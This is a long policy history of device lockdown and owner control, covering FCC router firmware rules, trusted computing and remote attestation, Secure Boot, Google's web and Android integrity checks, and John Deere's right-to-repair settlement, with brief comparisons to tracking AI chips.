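Many router owners replace the manufacturer's firmware with free systems such as DD-WRT and OpenWrt. Some want security fixes that the manufacturer has stopped issuing, and others want to extend their home network's range or join a neighbourhood network. In July 2014 the FCC asked manufacturers seeking approval for unlicensed 5 GHz ("U-NII") devices, in general terms, how they would prevent unauthorised changes (*Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, 2014). In the next version, the FCC told applicants to describe how they protected a device from third-party firmware "such as DD-WRT" (*Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, 2015).

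That wording reached manufacturers shortly before they had to comply. According to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2015), they could no longer get new products approved under the old rules after 2 June 2015, and a year later they could no longer market products approved under those rules.

The FCC's concern was the radio, but manufacturers had reasons to lock the whole router. Hackaday's *FCC Clears the Air with Wi-Fi Software Updates* (2015) points out that cheap routers put most of their functions on a few highly integrated chips. An FCC spokesman said that there was no ban on open-source firmware, but a Benton Institute news summary noted that blocking all of it might be the easiest course for hardware makers. In a Linux developers' email thread that included Broadcom engineer van Spriel, one participant reported that a company was considering Secure Boot and similar locks,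 and that a group working with OpenWrt wanted to offer companies a less harmful way to comply. For manufacturers, annoying a small share of customers by locking too much was a smaller risk than losing approval to sell the product by locking too little.

TP-Link, a large router maker, adopted a fix that blocked all software changes, including those unrelated to the radio, according to CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016), a post by communications lawyers.

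The protest came in 2015, when the FCC proposed extending the software rule to more kinds of radio equipment. Engineers and hobbyists formed a coalition called Save Wifi, and the EFF reopened a website it had built for the net neutrality dispute. The FCC received thousands of comments, including those that more than 1,000 people sent through the EFF's site. In November, the FCC's chief engineer, Julius Knapp, wrote in *Clearing the Air on Wi-Fi Software Updates* (Knapp, 2015) that the agency had never meant to require "wholesale blocking" of open-source firmware and was revising its guidance that day.

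In the new version the FCC no longer mentioned DD-WRT and instead asked how a manufacturer that allowed third-party firmware would keep the radio within its approved limits. This permitted open routers but did not require them. A manufacturer could still answer that nobody else could access the device's memory, and at least one did.

### The TP-Link settlement

In August 2016 the FCC announced a settlement with TP-Link over several routers that let users change the country setting, which allowed American owners to exceed the permitted power on some channels. Those channels were in the 2.4 GHz band, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016), so the violation was unrelated to the airport radars.

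The Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* reports that TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and run a compliance programme, and that it stopped selling the routers at fault. TP-Link also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers to let customers install third-party firmware.

EFF (2016) called this a win and said that TP-Link would have to allow such firmware. The commitment was weaker in practice, because a week later TP-Link said that developers must first demonstrate that their software gave no access to the radio's frequency or power controls. Volunteers therefore had to satisfy a company that had recently blocked their firmware.

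No FCC rule required a router to accept other people's software, and the agency had not proposed one. For its firmware clause, the settlement cited only a general policy of encouraging innovation, and CommLawBlog's lawyers could not recall an earlier settlement that had turned a policy into a duty in this way. The FCC could order a lock on the radio, but it got the rest of the router opened to other software only because one company under investigation agreed to it. Other makers could still choose whether to allow it. Linksys worked with open-source developers on routers that met the rules, and Asus said it would keep supporting people who modified its products.

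### Locking only the radio

The result was a split between the router's main processor and its radio. The main processor runs an operating system that the owner may replace. The radio has its own low-level firmware or factory settings, which fix the permitted frequencies and maximum power and require it to avoid radar. An owner can install OpenWrt and change almost everything about how the network behaves, but the radio will not use a channel or power level outside its limits, whatever the operating system's settings.

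Most of the people who had written to the FCC could accept this compromise, since they wanted security updates and better features rather than illegally high transmission power, but free-software campaigners could not. ThinkPenguin, which sells hardware for free software, objected in *FCC Threat* that developers would never get the radio's source code, which they needed for proper mesh networking, where routers relay one another's traffic. The EFF similarly complained that an owner can't fully control a router whose radio runs closed code. The compromise therefore isolated the people who objected to any lock.

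The Wi-Fi rules could be met by locking only the radio, because they concern a few settings in one part of the router. The broadcast flag regulated what happened to a programme after reception, so a lock on copying had to follow the data through the whole machine. In a PC, that meant the hard disk, the video output and any software that handled the file. The FCC even forbade passing a flagged programme in unencrypted, compressed form through the slots that hold a PC's expansion cards.

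Proposals for AI chips fall on both sides of this boundary. A location check occupies only a small part of the chip's firmware, so the customer can run any other software. Enforcing a rule about which computations a chip may perform requires monitoring the chip's main work, as the flag did for the devices it covered.

### Europe's unused clause

The European Union wrote a broader version into its Radio Equipment Directive of 2014. Article 3(3)(i) provides for equipment that accepts new software only after the hardware and software have been shown to comply together. Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigned against what it called "radio lockdown", argued that this would shut out small developers, because few volunteers could test their firmware on every model of router. The clause has the same flaw as the FCC's 2015 guidance, because it sets rules for the software loaded into a device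 rather than limits for the radio.

The clause does not bind manufacturers until the European Commission adopts further legislation specifying which classes of equipment it covers. By mid-2025 the Commission had not done so, although it had activated neighbouring clauses on network security, privacy and fraud, which began to apply that August. The European campaigners had not won repeal of the clause or a settled exemption for open firmware, but the clause had remained in law for more than a decade without taking effect.

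### Authority and engineering

The broadcast flag failed because the FCC lacked the legal authority to require it. Thousands of objections had not stopped the agency, and televisions would otherwise have had to include the lock from July 2005. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act are asking Congress for an explicit mandate to track AI chips, which would avoid the argument that defeated the flag.

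The FCC's power to protect the radars was never in serious doubt. In the flag case, the judges had cited its express authority to prevent interference between stations, and a router that interferes with a radar is transmitting when it does so. The router dispute was about how much of the device the lock should cover, which was mostly an engineering question. That is also why protest worked in 2015 after failing in 2003. Router owners wanted things that the FCC had no reason to prevent, so it could satisfy them and still protect the radars. By contrast, some of the flag's opponents wanted to send television programmes over the internet, which the FCC meant to restrict.

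The FCC has since gone much further with routers, using explicit authority from Congress. In March 2026 it relied on a 2019 statute to add all foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List to Include Foreign-Manufactured Consumer Routers*. New models can't get approval without an exemption. The listing also generally prohibits changes to approved models, as *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026) explains. That would have stopped manufacturers from sending security patches to routers in people's homes, so the FCC had to issue a waiver immediately. In May it extended the waiver to at least January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026). By September Asus had an exemption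 for its routers until March 2028 but TP-Link had none, according to TechSpot's *Asus routers escape US router ban, but TP-Link is still waiting* (2026).

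## Remote attestation on PCs, browsers and phones

Remote attestation lets others refuse a device based on the software it reports running, whereas the FCC's router rule limited what a device could do. Since 2002, companies have tried to bring remote attestation to PCs, web browsers and phones. Those attempts are the closest precedent for attesting AI workloads, because in both cases the owner holds the machine and cannot alter its report.

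### Palladium

In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a security project for a future version of Windows that it later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. The hardware specification came from an industry consortium, now called the Trusted Computing Group, whose members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD. It described the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip for the PC's main circuit board. Together the two projects would have given PCs four new features:

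- Curtained memory would stop programs, and even the operating system, from reading another program's data.
- Secure input and output would hide typing and the screen from spying software.
- Sealed storage would encrypt a file so that only the program that made it could open it, and only on the same PC.
- Remote attestation would report on the PC's software to outsiders.

In *Trusted Computing*, Seth Schoen (2003), staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, considered all four features useful and objected only to how the companies had designed attestation. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, was more hostile. His *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) described how a film studio might use the system. As the PC starts, the TPM chip records a hash of its hardware and software. When a customer orders a film, the chip certifies to the studio's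 server that an approved player is running and that other programs can't interfere with it. The server sends the film in encrypted form, and the chip releases the key only while the PC stays in its approved state. The studio could attach any condition the player could enforce, such as a charge of a dollar for each viewing or a limit on the customer's location.

The developers replied that attestation was voluntary because an owner could decline to give a report or switch the chip off. Anderson thought this freedom would matter little once enough other people relied on the system. A law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need a signed certificate from each client before moving the files to a rival word processor. An owner who switched the chip off would lose access to protected files and perhaps to online banking.

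At a symposium in Berlin, Anderson applied the same reasoning to governments. The example was an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all of China's PCs. Anderson asked which the Chinese would fear more, and conceded that the scenario was a slight exaggeration. But China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip was based on much the same fear.

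Some opposition to Palladium rested on mistakes. Many people believed that a trusted PC would refuse to run unapproved programs, but Schoen pointed out that nothing in the specifications required this. *TCPA rebuttal*, a reply to Anderson's FAQ, objected that the FAQ lumped together the chip, Microsoft's project and DRM, and argued that hardware able to protect a film could equally protect a person's own keys and files. That is true, but the reply does not settle Anderson's main complaint, which was about who would set the rules.

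### Owner override

Schoen's case against attestation started from the common practice of making one web browser impersonate another. Customers did this when some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and users of rival browsers got into Microsoft's MSN site the same way when it briefly refused to serve them. Schoen argued that this protected owners, because a company that can't tell what software its customers use can't force them to use its own. Attestation would have removed that protection, letting a Microsoft file server refuse Samba, the free program that lets other systems share files with Windows, and letting a messaging service shut out rival apps for good.

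According to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), companies developing trusted computing had asked their critics how to redesign the technology so that it mainly served users, and Schoen was already working on an answer called owner override.

In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen explained how an override would work inside the TPM. The chip keeps hashes of the PC's software in a set of registers and signs their contents when somebody requests an attestation. With an override, an owner who was physically at the machine could make the chip sign other values instead. A virus could not do this, because it would lack the owner's credentials and could not be physically present. A remote party could therefore still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge, but not changes the owner had made deliberately and wished to hide.

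Schoen was frank about what this would give up:

| Aim | PC without attestation | With attestation | With attestation and owner override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that a virus has altered the software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let a company enforce rules on PCs that it owns | Difficult | Yes | Yes |
| Stop cheating in online games | No | Yes | No |
| Trust calculations that strangers run on their own PCs | No | Yes | No |
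| Enforce DRM, or lock out rival software, against the owner's wishes | Difficult | Yes | Difficult |

To verify an AI developer's training run, a regulator would need to trust calculations done on someone else's machine, and an owner override would make that impossible.

Some readers thought the proposal defeated itself. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post otherwise fairly friendly to Schoen, compared it to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and suggested that asking for attestation's removal would be more sensible. The blogger also argued that Schoen was comparing the wrong alternatives, because without attestation, companies might not trust customers' machines enough to offer some services at all. The post blamed much of the lock-in on sealed storage, a feature Schoen accepted.

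The comparison with forged certificates goes too far, because an employer would still get reliable reports from its own PCs and a bank would still learn that a virus had infected a customer's machine. But the post is right about all cases where the recipient of the report distrusts the computer's owner, which include nearly all the uses that film studios and game companies wanted.

In *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold (2003) thought that a company could get around the override by requiring a secret that sealed storage released only to its own program. He also thought the override would ruin every service that had to guard against dishonest users, including those unrelated to DRM, and might in some cases be illegal under laws such as the DMCA.

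Bechtold suggested leaving the reports accurate and regulating what companies did with them. Under such a rule, a messaging service could have refused a rival's app for being insecure, but not for being a competitor. The antitrust settlement between Microsoft and the US government had already made a similar distinction, letting Microsoft withhold technical information for security reasons but not merely to prevent competition. Bechtold admitted that firms could easily disguise commercial motives as security concerns, and doubted that the United States would adopt such a rule soon. He expected lawyers to prefer regulation and technologists to prefer the override. Only Bechtold's approach could work for AI chips, since a regulator would still receive a true report and the law could limit its use.

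The Trusted Computing Group's members resisted the override, according to Schoen, and the TPM never gained one.

### Direct anonymous attestation

The consortium was more willing to compromise on privacy. Each TPM carries a unique, permanent key called the endorsement key. If the chip signed its reports with that key, different websites could all recognise the same PC, which had been the objection to the Pentium III's serial number. Anderson believed that the serial number was Intel's first step towards putting the TPM's functions inside the processor, and that the hostile reaction led the company to seek safety in a consortium.

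The consortium's first remedy was a trusted intermediary, or "privacy CA", which would check the endorsement key and then vouch for the PC under a different one. But the intermediary would know which PC was behind each new key. Version 1.2 of the TPM specification added a better method, direct anonymous attestation, which the cryptographers Brickell, Camenisch and Chen had devised. Leung, Chen and Mitchell, in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, describe how it works:

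1. The TPM holds a secret number, f, that nobody else knows.
2. It identifies itself to an organisation called the issuer with its endorsement key, and sends a disguised version of f.
3. The TPM and the issuer jointly compute a certificate for f, although the issuer never sees f itself.
4. When a website asks for a signature, the TPM proves mathematically that it has a certificate from that issuer and that it signed with the matching secret, and it reveals neither.

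The website can verify that a genuine TPM signed the message but not which one. The design should keep the issuer and the website from identifying the PC even if they pool their records. A website and a user can also agree to a form of signature that lets the site recognise repeat visits but not match them with visits to other sites.

The researcher Rudolph found a way for a dishonest issuer to break the anonymity. The issuer certifies its own working keys, so it could secretly use a different one for each PC, and the key a website used to check a signature would then identify the machine. Leung and colleagues thought this impractical on a large scale. With 100,000 or a million PCs, a website that looked up the keys in a public directory might have to try all of them for every signature, and any honest website would notice that the issuer had far too many keys. Tracking one person is much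 easier because the issuer needs only two keys, one for the target and one for everyone else, and the target can't tell. Leung and colleagues proposed that an independent auditor count how many TPMs shared each key.

Anonymous attestation addressed the privacy objection to Intel's serial number but not Schoen's objection. A bank using it could still turn away a customer whose PC ran unapproved software, even without learning who the customer was. Anonymous attestation would also be of little use for AI chips, because offline licences and location checks both depend on identifying a particular chip.

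### What Microsoft shipped

In 2004 Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* that Microsoft had dropped the project because its partners would not rewrite their applications for it. Microsoft denied this, and a product manager told eWeek that the project was "alive and kicking". A year later Microsoft confirmed to IT World Canada that it had postponed most of the plan and that only a feature called secure startup would appear in the next version of Windows, later named Vista.

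Microsoft's secure startup feature encrypts the hard disk with a key that the TPM protects. A thief who moves the disk to another PC, or starts the stolen PC with a different operating system, can't decrypt it. The legitimate user can still copy every file. Schoen (2005) reported that Microsoft had left out remote attestation, which the EFF had fought. Schoen welcomed this but warned that secure startup might make it easier to introduce later versions that restricted users.

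The available evidence suggests the campaigners had little to do with this outcome. Microsoft attributed it to feedback from customers and software developers, and to new processors that offered some similar protection more cheaply. Developers had the clearest reason to object, since they would have had to rebuild their programs around a protected component. Unlimited Freedom had predicted in 2003 that attestation would be among the last features to arrive because it needed a worldwide system of keys that everybody trusted. That forecast was more accurate than Anderson's. No law forced adoption either, since Senator Fritz Hollings's bill to require such technology in all consumer electronics had failed.

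The chip spread anyway, and Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires one. Most PCs sold today can therefore produce the reports that alarmed Schoen, and the owner can't falsify them, but few of the services that home users depend on request them.

### TiVo and the consumer clause

While Microsoft was scaling back its plans, the free-software movement was trying to use its own copyright licence to stop locks. The dispute began with TiVo's recorders, which ran the Linux operating system but rejected versions that owners had altered. According to *GPLv3's device-related language evolves* (LinuxDevices, 2007), owners could get around this only by extreme measures such as replacing a memory chip.

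Early drafts of version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) treated signing keys as part of a program's source code. Anyone who distributed a covered program in a locked device would have had to hand over the keys, whoever the customer was. Device makers objected. In 2007, the Free Software Foundation limited this requirement to "User Products" in the third draft and explained why in its *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale*.

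GPLv3 took the core of its definition of a "User Product" from a US consumer-warranty law, which covers goods "normally used for personal, family, or household purposes", and added anything designed or sold to go into a home. Doubtful cases count as consumer products. The test is how people normally use that kind of product, so a company that buys a television recorder for its lobby has the same right to the keys as a household.

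The foundation had found that some companies and governments with large computer systems "actually want their systems not to be under their own control". Consumers had only "weak and unorganized market power" and could not easily reject locked products. The foundation still called technical barriers to modification wrong in all circumstances, but decided that the main problem was not with business customers.

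The most demanding of the user-control movements had concluded that institutional buyers, who are also the main buyers of AI accelerators, did not need its protection. This helps the AI proposals less than it may seem to, because the organisations in the foundation's account had chosen their locks, while a cloud company that had to obtain a government licence for its chips would not have chosen that restriction.

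The final licence, which the foundation published on 29 June 2007, contains other limits. A manufacturer may sell a device whose software nobody, including the manufacturer, can change. A network operator may exclude a modified device if the change seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules. The foundation also left out medical implants, because there might be legitimate safety rules against reckless changes to them.

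The Linux kernel, the program at the centre of the TiVo dispute, stayed under version 2 of the licence, so the clause never applied to it. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, disliked the anti-lock terms. A manufacturer can still put Linux in a locked consumer device if it avoids the programs that moved to version 3.

### Secure Boot

In 2011 Microsoft announced that PC makers who wanted to use the Windows 8 logo would have to include Secure Boot, a version of the start-up check described earlier. Each PC would keep its own list of trusted signatures. Microsoft's key would be on every Windows PC, but Linux supporters feared that theirs would be left out.

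In October 2011, the Free Software Foundation (2011) published a statement for the public to sign and proposed calling Secure Boot "Restricted Boot" if it stopped people from installing other software. The foundation's director, John Sullivan (2012), announced in *Signing FSF statement against Restricted Boot* that the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had signed in June 2012. By December the statement had more than 41,000 signatures, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Campaigning To Stop UEFI SecureBoot*.

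Microsoft at first defended itself by saying that PC makers would decide how to use Secure Boot. Its certification rules of December 2011 then made that decision for them, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 8 Secure Boot ARM Hardware* (2012) reported. Ordinary PCs, which use Intel-type processors, had to let a physically present user turn Secure Boot off or use a "custom mode" to add signatures for other operating systems. The rules prohibited both options on devices with ARM processors, which Microsoft was then introducing mainly in tablets.

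Aaron Williamson, a lawyer at the Software Freedom Law Center, saw this as proof that security was not the motive. If custom mode were dangerous, Microsoft would not have required it on PCs. In *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices* (2012), Williamson offered three commercial explanations:

- Intel had helped to found the body that wrote the Secure Boot standard, and Microsoft's rules for PCs followed that body's recommendations closely.
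- Many customers still wanted to install Windows 7 or XP on new PCs, and Secure Boot would have blocked those too. ARM devices had no older versions of Windows to support.
- Microsoft had about 90 per cent of the market for PC operating systems and had reason to fear antitrust regulators. Its share of the mobile market was tiny.

The foundation published its statement about two months before Microsoft released its rules, so the statement may have had some effect. But public pressure doesn't easily explain why the rules treated PCs and ARM devices differently, since the campaigners objected to locks on both. Microsoft's customers and legal position explain the difference better.

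Microsoft kept this concession as a requirement for only one version of Windows. In 2015 it made the off switch optional for manufacturers of Windows 10 PCs, as TechRadar's *Microsoft's Windows 10 secure boot ruling spells trouble for Linux lovers, dual-booters* reported, but PC makers still commonly include it. The ban on turning off Secure Boot on ARM devices also weakened. Microsoft soon dropped the version of Windows that ran on the first ARM tablets, and several later Windows laptops with ARM processors let their owners turn Secure Boot off.

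Linux users also came to need the switch less because Microsoft signs other organisations' start-up software. The major versions of Linux use this service, so they start on most PCs with Secure Boot left on. That depends on Microsoft continuing to sign and on PC makers choosing to trust the separate key it uses for outsiders' software. In UEFI Forum's *UEFI Plugfest 2013 New Orleans Microsoft UEFI CA* (2013), a presentation to hardware makers, Microsoft noted that most new PCs trusted this key but were not required to.

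Secure Boot's custom mode gives owners nearly what Schoen had asked for, including the condition that they be physically present, but it covers only what the machine will start. It does not let owners hide from others that Secure Boot is off. For ten years that hardly mattered to home users. Then publishers of online games began to require Secure Boot as a defence against cheating, and *Battlefield 6*, released in 2025, will not run without it. Owners can still turn Secure Boot off, but they then lose access to such games, a consequence of the kind Anderson predicted.

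### Web Environment Integrity

In 2003 Schoen warned that websites might demand attestation from their visitors. Twenty years later, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for websites to do so. A website would request a token from the browser, which would pass the request to an attester, such as Google's own service on an Android phone. The attester would check the device and its software and sign the result. The website would then verify the signature and decide how to treat the visitor.

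Google wanted Web Environment Integrity mostly to catch fraud. According to 9to5Google, the stated uses included detecting fake engagement on social media, automated traffic in advertising, bulk account creation, and cheating in web games. Opponents called it DRM for the open web. Websites could have used it to turn away people with an unusual browser or a modified operating system, and nobody could have gotten around this by impersonating an approved browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, as did smaller browser companies such as Brave and Vivaldi.

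Google's engineers had foreseen the problem and were considering a "holdback", in which the browser would withhold the token at random on perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of visits, so that a website that refused everyone without a token would lose honest customers. Websites could still estimate how much of their traffic was fraudulent. Like Schoen's override, the holdback would have made the absence of a good report inconclusive, but reports would have been missing at random rather than when the owner chose. This was a promising compromise for measuring advertising fraud, though it was useless for a bank that wanted to check each customer. The engineers had not committed to it, and most critics doubted it would survive pressure from websites.

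The dispute became widely known in July 2023. Google restricted who could comment on the project, and public development stopped, according to Times News' *Google bins integrity API that looked more than a bit like* (2023). On 2 November the company announced that its Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal and began removing the experimental code from the browser. It replaced the proposal with a test of the narrower Android WebView Media Integrity API, which covers only web content displayed inside Android apps. A video service could use this API to check the app showing its player, but an ordinary website could not use it to check a visitor's browser.

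Apple had introduced something similar in 2022 with little protest. Its Private Access Tokens let a website confirm that a visitor is using a genuine Apple device, so the visitor can skip the puzzles that distinguish people from bots. Apple checks the device without learning which website asked, a separate company issues the token without learning which device it is for, and the website sees only a valid token. Direct anonymous attestation splits up information in a similar way.

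WinBuzzer's *Google Yields to Community Pressure, Shelves Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) attributes the quieter reaction to Apple's token to Safari's smaller market share, which probably explains most of the difference. A website that admitted only Apple customers would lose most of its visitors, so it can offer the token as a convenience but cannot require it. Chrome's share was large enough for a website to require Google's token, and several other browsers, including Edge and Brave, are built on the same code. Apple's token also replaced something that users disliked, while Google's had no obvious benefit for the person whose device was being checked.

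### Android phones

The protest kept attestation out of web browsers, but Android apps already had it. WinBuzzer noted at the time that Google ran two such services. The more important one is Play Integrity, which lets an app request a verdict from Google Play on both the phone and the app itself. The app's server then reads the result. Banks, games and payment apps use Play Integrity to detect tampered-with phones.

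Google certifies which phones and operating systems pass the full Play Integrity check. GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android with a strong reputation for security, does not pass, and some apps won't run on it. Its developers argue that apps could instead use Android's built-in hardware attestation, which can identify GrapheneOS accurately and let each app's maker decide whether to accept it. That would be attestation with a wider list of approved software, close to Bechtold's proposal that companies should not reject a system that is equally secure. Google has not made the change. Few people run a modified operating system, and most Android owners never notice Play Integrity.

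Google's next restriction, announced in August 2025, affected far more people. Certified Android phones would install only apps whose developers had registered with Google and proved their identity, even when the app came from outside Google's store. The phone itself refuses the app, so this is a firmware lock rather than attestation. Google said the rule would protect people from criminals who trick them into installing malicious software, and that it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in its own store. It planned to start enforcing the rule in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026, and in other countries from 2027.

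F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free software, said that the rule would end the project in its existing form. It distributes apps from many independent developers, and it could not force them all to register or register their apps for them. Its supporters started the Keep Android Open campaign, which other digital-rights groups joined.

Google partly relented within three months. In November 2025 it promised a simpler type of account for students and hobbyists, and an "advanced flow" through which experienced users could still install apps from unregistered developers. Under the procedure it described in March 2026, the owner turns on the phone's developer settings, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, and waits a day before giving final approval. The wait is meant to hinder phone scammers, who rely on urgency. The permission can then last for a week or indefinitely.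 Developers can still install apps from a computer by cable.

The result resembles Microsoft's rule for Secure Boot on PCs. The owner can remove the lock, but only deliberately and in person, and most people never will. Keep Android Open still wanted Google to withdraw the requirement, because a store that must put each new user through a day-long procedure will lose most of them. On Google's timetable, the rule took effect in the first four countries with the procedure in place and the registration requirement intact. Play Integrity has no equivalent procedure, so an owner who replaces the phone's operating system can't change Google's verdict.

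## John Deere tractors and the right to repair

John Deere's customers are farmers, whom legislators in rural states can't easily ignore, whereas few legislators hear from people inconvenienced by Google's Play Integrity check. Deere & Company, which owns the brand, is the largest maker of farm machinery in the United States. In July 2026, after more than ten years of campaigning by farmers and consumer groups, it agreed to supply owners with repair software that it had reserved for its dealers. The agreement does not let owners change the software inside the tractor.

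### Control units and payload files

In the late 1980s Deere began fitting its large tractors and combine harvesters with electronic control units, small computers that each run one function of the machine. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Amended Complaint* against Deere (2025), a large machine can now contain more than 20 of them. When a unit detects a problem, it stores a numbered fault code, which a mechanic reads by connecting a laptop running Deere's diagnostic program.

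Deere made two versions of the program. Dealers had Service ADVISOR, which it developed around 1999. From 2017 farmers could subscribe to Customer Service ADVISOR, which cost $3,160 for the first year and did less. The difference mattered most when a control unit failed. A dealer replaced one like this:

1. The mechanic fits the new unit and connects the laptop.
2. The mechanic enters the tractor's serial number.
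3. The program downloads software for that particular machine from Deere's server. Deere calls this a payload file.
4. The program installs the file, and the new unit can then communicate with the rest of the tractor.

The farmers' version of the program could not install payload files, so a farmer could bolt on the right part and still have a tractor that did not work properly. Some sensors and valves also needed payload files. Dealers could not change the software either, because their program only installed the file as Deere had written it.

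A fault code can also disable a machine that has nothing wrong with it. *Service Obstructor* (O'Reilly, 2023), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, describes how the nephew of Kevin Anderson, a Maryland farmer, ran a tractor out of the fluid that its emission controls use. The tractor cut its own power, as designed. Refilling the tank did not restore power, because only the dealer's program could clear the code. Anderson paid $500 to have the tractor hauled to the dealership and lost the use of it for two to three days.

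Farmers often could not tell in advance whether a fault would need a dealer. The FTC examined the fault codes for 14 families of equipment and found 2,958 that only a dealer could resolve. Just 185 of these came with a message to contact a dealer.

### What it cost farmers

Campaigners usually say that repair restrictions cost farmers $4.2 billion a year. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund reached this figure by adding $3 billion for lost working time to $1.2 billion for dealers' higher charges. The $3 billion comes from a survey of 53 farmers in 14 states, who lost an average of $3,348 a year to delays. FERN, a news organisation that covers farming, explains that the estimate assumes farmers across the country have similar losses. The total is therefore a guess, because 53 farmers are too few to support that assumption, the survey's sponsors, PIRG and the National Farmers Union, were campaigning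 on the issue, and farmers with a grievance were the most likely to respond.

There is better evidence that dealers charged more. The surveyed farmers put the difference at $58.90 an hour, according to the trade-press report *Right-to-Repair Impact on Dealers, Deere, Other OEMs*. In Deere's own analysis, which the FTC obtained, independent mechanics' average rates matched or exceeded the dealers' in only two states. Dealers also fitted Deere parts almost every time, while farmers and independent shops often bought cheaper ones, so Deere had a reason to want the work done at a dealership.

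### The copyright exemption

The first dispute was over Section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. In the rulemaking that ended in 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others asked for an exemption for vehicle software. Deere opposed it, arguing that buyers received only an implied licence to run a tractor's software for the life of the vehicle. Many farmers learned from this that Deere did not think they owned the software in the tractors they had bought.

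The Librarian of Congress granted the exemption in October 2015 but delayed it for a year so that safety and environmental regulators could prepare. The exemption let owners of cars and farm vehicles bypass the locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify them. The 2018 version no longer required owners to do the work themselves, and the 2021 version added boats. In 2024 the Librarian also allowed owners to access the operating data their vehicles produce.

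This gave farmers limited help because exemptions do not cover the sale of tools. Breaking a lock also did not give farmers a payload file, which came from Deere's server through a program that Deere licensed only to dealers. Campaigners therefore focused on making Deere hand over the program.

### The memorandum and Colorado's law

On 8 January 2023, Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm organisation. Deere promised farmers and independent repair shops access to its tools and manuals on fair terms. The Farm Bureau agreed to discourage its state branches from supporting repair bills that went further.

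O'Reilly and other campaigners tested the result a month later by connecting two laptops to the same tractor, one running the dealer's version of the program and the other the farmer's. For one stored fault, the dealer's version displayed an explanation that the signal for the emissions-fluid level was slightly low, and the farmer's version did not. The dealer's version also linked each code to the right page of the manual, while a farmer who searched for the same code got three results with identical descriptions, only the third of which was useful. The farmer's version had no access to Deere's database of known problems and could not install payload files. The test covered one tractor, and the campaigners chose the examples, but the FTC later described the same gaps using Deere's own records.

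Deere could withhold all this without breaking its promise, because the memorandum defined "software" as Customer Service ADVISOR. O'Reilly also objected that the memorandum gave farmers no legal recourse and let a manufacturer withdraw with as little as 15 days' notice. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later wrote to Deere that the agreement looked like an attempt to head off legislation. The FTC made the same accusation, quoting a Deere employee who wrote that the price of the farmers' program would deter nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

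In April 2023 Colorado became the first state to pass a repair law for farm equipment, which took effect in 2024. Manufacturers must supply parts, manuals, software tools and embedded software to owners and independent shops on fair and reasonable terms, and the state can treat a refusal as a deceptive trade practice. The law does not authorise owners to disable safety warnings permanently or to breach emissions rules. Cade (2023), a repair campaigner who reviewed the bill for legislators in Vermont, argued that the bill avoided the copyright problem because owners would be using the manufacturer's own software.

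### The antitrust case

The FTC sued Deere on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended. Illinois and Minnesota joined at the start, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin soon followed. The agency argued that Deere had monopolised the market for repairs that require the full program, not that farmers had a right to the software. It said Deere's dealers had a 100 per cent share of that market because nobody else could get the program.

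Deere called the suit baseless and said it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them directly (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, Associated Press). The company had long defended its restrictions on grounds of safety, pollution and intellectual property. The FTC called these reasons a pretext. It quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and noted that Deere already enabled independent repair in other countries.

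In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston denied Deere's request for an early ruling in its favor, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). Deere settled a separate class action by farmers for $99 million in April 2026, with no finding of wrongdoing. It settled with the FTC and the states on 8 July.

### What the settlement requires

The parties filed their proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. For ten years Deere must give owners and independent shops repair resources equivalent to those it gives its dealers. The FTC lists the main ones:

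- reading and clearing fault codes
- installing software on electronic parts, including pairing new parts with a machine
- restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown, the problem that stopped Anderson's tractor
- searching the manuals and the database of known problems

Deere had to provide most of these at once, through a newer program called Operations Center PRO Service. It has until 31 December 2026 to add the rest, including the ability to work offline. The states had originally asked for the dealers' program for large tractors and combines, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison sues Deere & Company to protect farmers* (2025), but the order covers all Deere farm equipment that depends on digital electronics.

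Several clauses address the ways Deere had avoided its earlier promises. A fair price must take into account what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. Deere must make any new repair tool available to farmers once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that this threshold separates finished products from pilots. Deere must instruct its dealers to promote the tools and not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. It must also report to the FTC every 60 days until the rollout is complete, and then once a year.

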